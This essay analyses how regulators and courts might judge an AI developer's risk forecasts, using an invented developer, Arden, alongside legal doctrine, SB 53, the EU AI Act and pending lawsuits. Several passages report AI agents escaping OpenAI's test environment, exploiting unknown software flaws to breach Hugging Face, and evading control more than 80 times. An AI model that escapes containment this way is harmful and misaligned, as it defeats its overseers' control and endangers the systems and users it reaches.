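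Significance tests are still useful for findings about a developer's method, because they limit how often a regulator that tests a dozen developers every year objects to correct forecasts. The regulator should then check how probable an error is. A product of e-values of exactly 20 is enough to reject a forecast at the 5% level, but it left the more trusting regulator with a 51% probability of an error, which barely meets the balance of probabilities.

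An accusation of dishonesty usually needs more evidence than the incident itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of developers who publish a 1% forecast privately estimate the risk at 10%, that the rest believe their forecast, and that private estimates are accurate. After an incident, the chance that Arden was dishonest is 17%. Investigators then find an internal memo at Arden with a 10% estimate. If half of dishonest developers and 1% of honest ones would have such a memo, the memo alone would raise the chance of dishonesty from 2% to 51%, and the memo and the incident together would raise it to 91%. The combined figure assumes that honest developers with such a memo are no more likely than other honest developers to have an incident.

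Accusations with several elements cause another difficulty. Suppose a court thinks it 70% likely that Arden's statement was misleading and 60% likely that Arden knew this. Each element passes 50%, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 42%. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) would avoid this "conjunction paradox" by comparing the probabilities of the two sides' accounts instead of measuring one account against 50%. Schachtman Law rejects his claim that courts have misunderstood their own standard.

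Such a comparison could be dangerous when applied to risk forecasts. If a court considered true risks of 1% and 10% equally plausible before the incident, the incident alone would make 10% ten times as probable as 1%. Arden would then lose, and so would every developer that correctly forecast 1% and then had an incident.

### Who should set the starting probability

With a 50% standard and a likelihood ratio of 10, Arden loses if the starting probability of an understatement is above 9.1% and wins otherwise. The result also depends on which true risk Arden's 1% forecast is compared with. The regulator that started at 20% reached 71% by comparing the forecast with a true risk of 10%, but would have reached only 33% by comparing it with 2%.

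Arden would want a starting probability close to zero, while investigators who had spent a year on the case might want one high enough to justify their work. A jury would choose one after hearing about the incident, without stating it. It would be better for a technical body that doesn't bring cases to set both the starting probability and the alternative before the release.

There is little record yet of how similar forecasts turned out, so the body might have to publish a range, and the authority could act only if the whole range led to the same result. With a range from 5% to 20%, Arden's incident gives a probability between 34% and 71%. The authority could not make a finding that requires more than 50%, because the probability might be lower than that, but it could issue an order that requires only 10%.

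Competitors' poor forecasts are a fair reason to look at Arden's estimate again, but Arden shouldn't be fined mainly because of them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, yet few people would want a court to make him pay on that evidence.

### A threshold based on the costs of error

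How sure an authority needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose an unnecessary order to reassess would cost Arden $100,000 in staff time, and failing to order a necessary one would cost the public $900,000 on average. The $900,000 is roughly the average extra damage each year if the yearly chance of a $10 million loss is 10% instead of 1%, assuming a reassessment would lead Arden to remove the extra risk.

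Let p be the probability that the forecast was too low. Giving the order has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × $100,000, and not giving it has one of p × $900,000. The order is worthwhile if the second amount is larger, which happens when p is above 10%. In general, an authority should act when

p > cost of a false finding / (cost of a false finding + cost of a missed one)

If a false finding and a missed finding are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. When the penalty is a fine, a false finding also damages the company's reputation and discourages other developers from publishing forecasts. If that makes it three times as harmful as a missed finding, the threshold is 75%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 91%.

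The next table shows how high the starting probability must be for incidents alone to reach each threshold. It compares 1% with 10% and assumes every year has at least one incident.

| Threshold | Starting probability needed with one incident | With two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 66% | 16% |

One incident is therefore enough to justify ordering Arden to reassess the risk, unless the regulator was almost certain beforehand that Arden was right. The two regulators who disagree about whether Arden understated the risk can agree on this order. Even if they were 95% sure that the estimate was too low, they would still need other evidence that Arden had been careless or dishonest.

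### How the standard affects developers' behaviour

The formula treats developers' behaviour as fixed, but developers would respond to the rule. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should have to be to maximise social welfare. Requiring weaker evidence deters more harmful behaviour but also discourages useful behaviour, because people who do nothing wrong are more likely to be punished. The best requirement depends on the size of these effects, and Kaplow concludes that it has almost nothing to do with the reasoning behind the balance of probabilities.

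Suppose 98 of 100 developers test carefully and each have a 1% risk of an incident per year, while the other two are careless and each have a 10% risk. On average, the careful developers cause 0.98 incidents a year and the careless ones 0.2, so there is only a 17% chance that a developer that has an incident was careless. If the regulator had to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities, it could never fine a developer because of an incident alone.

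But a fine of $100 million after every incident would cost a careless developer $10 million a year on average and a careful one $1 million. Developers could therefore justify spending up to $9 million a year on being careful, and the fine might be why 98 of them are. If the regulator abolished the fine because most of the companies that paid it had done nothing wrong, more developers might become careless.

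The fine would also discourage some careful developers from releasing useful models. A regulator could make the fine less unfair by presenting it as a charge for causing damage, which requires no finding about the forecast.

The best standard of proof may also depend on how cases reach the authority. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds important differences between investigations that follow a harmful act and random audits. In the earlier example of 100 releases, 20 of them poorly tested, investigations after incidents would examine 0.8 well-tested releases on average, while a random audit of 20 releases would examine an average of 16. If reviewers wrongly condemn one well-tested release in ten, the investigations would produce an average of 0.08 false findings and the audit would produce 1.6. An authority might therefore want stronger evidence before it fines a company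 it audited at random.

### When an accident is evidence of negligence

Under the legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", an accident can itself be evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what the workers had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses without negligence. In the traditional American version of the doctrine, the accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it, and the victim must not have contributed to it.

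An accident that is rare when people are careful isn't necessarily evidence of negligence, since it may also be rare when they are careless. If 20 of 100 releases were poorly tested, and poor testing raises the risk of an incident from 1% to 5%, there is a 56% probability that a release with an incident was poorly tested. That just meets the balance-of-probabilities standard. If poor testing raised the risk only to 3%, the probability would be 43%, which is too low to meet it.

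Arden could also object that it didn't control everything, because customers gave the model its tasks and tools. OpenAI would find this harder to argue about the Hugging Face breach, since the agents and the test environment were its own. But its agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so a careful company might also have failed to contain them. Even where the doctrine supports a finding of negligence, the company's forecast could still have been right.

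### Predictions and opinions in securities law

Investors often sue companies whose optimistic statements turned out to be wrong, so American courts have long experience in distinguishing bad predictions from fraud. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder of the bank holding company Chase Manhattan sued after some of its loans and investments went bad. Judge Henry Friendly rejected the complaint because it mostly took disclosures from later annual reports and alleged that they should have appeared in earlier ones. Friendly called this "fraud by hindsight".

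By the same reasoning, a critic who accused Anthropic of fraud would need evidence that the company already knew in February about the unfiltered contractor platforms. The fact that it later raised its rating to "low" wouldn't prove fraud.

The legal scholars Mitu Gulati, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Donald Langevoort argued in 2004 that judges often use the phrase "fraud by hindsight" to dismiss cases that seem weak, rather than to correct for hindsight bias. Judges usually do this before the investors who are suing have seen the company's internal documents, so the doctrine can also protect a company whose documents would have proved the fraud.

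In 1995 Congress gave companies a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements. In private lawsuits under the securities laws, a company isn't liable for a prediction if it identifies the statement as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also isn't liable if the investors can't prove that it knew the prediction was false or misleading.

Arden's 1% is a prediction, but "our filter runs on every session" is a statement of present fact, so the safe harbour wouldn't cover it. A warning that filters "may fail" wouldn't be very meaningful if Arden knew that they had already failed. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, which may matter for Anthropic, which filed an amended registration statement for a share sale in November 2026.

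Under a similar rule for AI, developers might publish more numbers, since they couldn't lose a lawsuit over an honest forecast. They might also add pages of standard warnings to every forecast. And if liability required actual knowledge, a developer would be legally safer if its staff never estimated the risk properly.

*Omnicare* (2015) deals with that last problem. The pharmacy company Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For instance, a company that says it believes its conduct is legal may mislead investors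 if it never consulted a lawyer.

Under this approach, "we believe the risk is 1%" would be false if Arden didn't believe it. "The risk is 1% because our filter runs on every session" would include a false statement of fact if the filter was off, even if Arden was sincere. Giving the 1% figure alone could also mislead if Arden had never tested the model with the tools customers use, since readers would assume it had. But Arden wouldn't have to disclose every disagreement. The court noted that a reasonable investor doesn't expect every fact to support an opinion, so one junior engineer's private guess of 10% would probably not matter, though a formal estimate by the safety team would.

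*Omnicare* concerned statements to investors, but the same questions can be asked about risk forecasts in general. A regulator could ask what work a reasonable reader would assume the developer had done to support a forecast, and then check whether the developer had done it.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". An estimate that turns out to be wrong therefore doesn't break the rule if it was both honest and careful, but sincerity alone doesn't excuse a careless one.

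Legislators amended the bill to add the exception and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final penalty clause, quoted in Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), applies to large developers and sets the amount by the severity of each violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private citizens cannot sue for violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

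The rule probably doesn't cover Arden's forecast, because $10 million of damage is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Lying about the chance of a $10 million incident would be illegal only under another law, such as the state's general ban on deceptive business practices.

Anthropic's February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons is a better fit, since it concerns catastrophes and came out after the law took effect. The words "very low but not negligible" would be hard to prove false. It would be easier to argue that the list of protections was misleading, because the filters didn't run on the contractor platforms. Anthropic says it hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk, which is evidence that it acted in good faith. It is less clear that the statement was reasonable, because a court might ask whether a careful company would have checked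 that its filters ran everywhere before relying on them. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) calls in its introductory findings for care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, which would favour a stricter standard where the risk is a biological attack.

SB 53 also makes a developer's published safety framework binding, so the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own commitments. If Arden had committed in its framework to run a filter on 99.9% of agent sessions, the state could check the logs to see whether the filter ran that often, without estimating a probability.

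The law is less useful when an estimate was reasonable but should now be higher. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 does not require a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system to reduce it. The paper also criticises the law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments.

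Evidence of dishonesty would probably have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and Kodama and Chen note that the violations can include false statements about catastrophic risk. But legislators removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, so some of the people best placed to notice that the filters were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have lacked this protection.

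### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

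Under the act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm, but it can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. So an evaluation after an incident could lead to a demand for better safeguards before anyone had proved fault. Similarly, a 10% threshold might justify an order to reassess but not a fine.

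According to Kodama and Chen, developers that sign the code of practice must also keep their risk-management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. This duty would help an authority judge whether an estimate was reasonable. If Arden's analysts received a bonus for meeting the launch date, a regulator could object to the bonus whether or not an incident followed.

The Commission's authority over incidents during testing is disputed. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face. If this view prevails, a developer couldn't avoid responsibility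 for a failed test by calling it research. But the act would apply only after the model had escaped, too late to prevent the escape.

### The cases so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier developer's risk forecast was wrong, though authorities have made allegations and asked questions.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI had published no probability for such an event, so the case is about its conduct and its statements about safeguards.

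The claim that the attack was foreseeable is open to hindsight bias, since everyone who judges it will know what happened. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Documents from those weeks could prove this without relying on the outcome. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" matters because missing the signs would mean OpenAI's monitoring was poor, while knowing of the escapes and continuing to promise strict control would mean the company deceived the public.

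OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That would be relevant to whether its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but it doesn't rebut the charge that its public assurances were misleading.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant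 for every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion.

In an earlier case, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If the state can produce those warnings, they would be the kind of evidence needed to support a charge of dishonesty.

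Four advocacy groups have sued five developers, partly because of the high risks their leaders have stated. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The groups want a court to stop the developers, who they say "are not wrong" about the dangers.

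Amodei's 25% estimate doesn't show that Anthropic's "low" rating was dishonest, because it concerned the future of AI as a whole, while the rating covers the company's present models. But if courts begin to treat candid estimates as admissions, developers will have another reason to publish low estimates or none.

The European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information in October about the summer's incidents. It received replies on 24 November and wants to know, among other things, how the companies have since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Its unnamed sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal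 research. If the Commission found such a failure, it would come close to finding an estimate unreasonable, but it has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

### Who should have to prove it

In each of these cases, the developer has most of the evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. One response would be to make developers prove their forecasts were sound, as bank supervisors did in 1996 with banks in Basel's yellow zone.

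The main argument for this is that the developer can produce the evidence much more easily. Arden knows which tests it ran and who disagreed with the 1% forecast, and a regulator might need years to find out. A developer that expected to have to defend its forecast would also keep better records.

However, if developers must prove that their forecasts were correct, one that forecast correctly but was unlucky might lose, because nobody can show from one release that the risk was 1% rather than 3%. Developers might also overstate every risk to protect themselves, which would make their forecasts useless. When a fine is severe enough to resemble a criminal punishment, requiring this proof also conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

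How much the burden of proof matters depends partly on the standard of proof. With a 50% standard, the regulator who puts the probability that Arden understated the risk at 71% finds against Arden whoever has the burden, and the regulator who puts it at 34% doesn't. The burden would decide the case only if the evidence were exactly balanced. With a 75% standard, the burden matters much more. At 71%, neither the regulator nor Arden can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses.

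Lawyers also distinguish this burden of persuasion from the *burden of production*, the duty to bring evidence. An authority could shift only the burden of production to Arden. After a serious incident, Arden would have a month to hand over its tests, calculations, earlier drafts and records of any internal disagreement. The authority would still have to prove that the estimate was unreasonable or dishonest. California already treats res ipsa loquitur similarly. Once its conditions are met, the defendant has to produce evidence that it wasn't negligent, but the victim still has to persuade the court.

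If Arden refused to produce its file, the authority could count the refusal as evidence of poor testing. Suppose 10% of developers that tested well would withhold their files, compared with 60% of those that tested badly. An incident had already raised the chance that a release was poorly tested from 20% to 56%, and a refusal would raise it to 88%. Arden could avoid that inference by handing over the file, even if nobody could prove that the risk was 1%.
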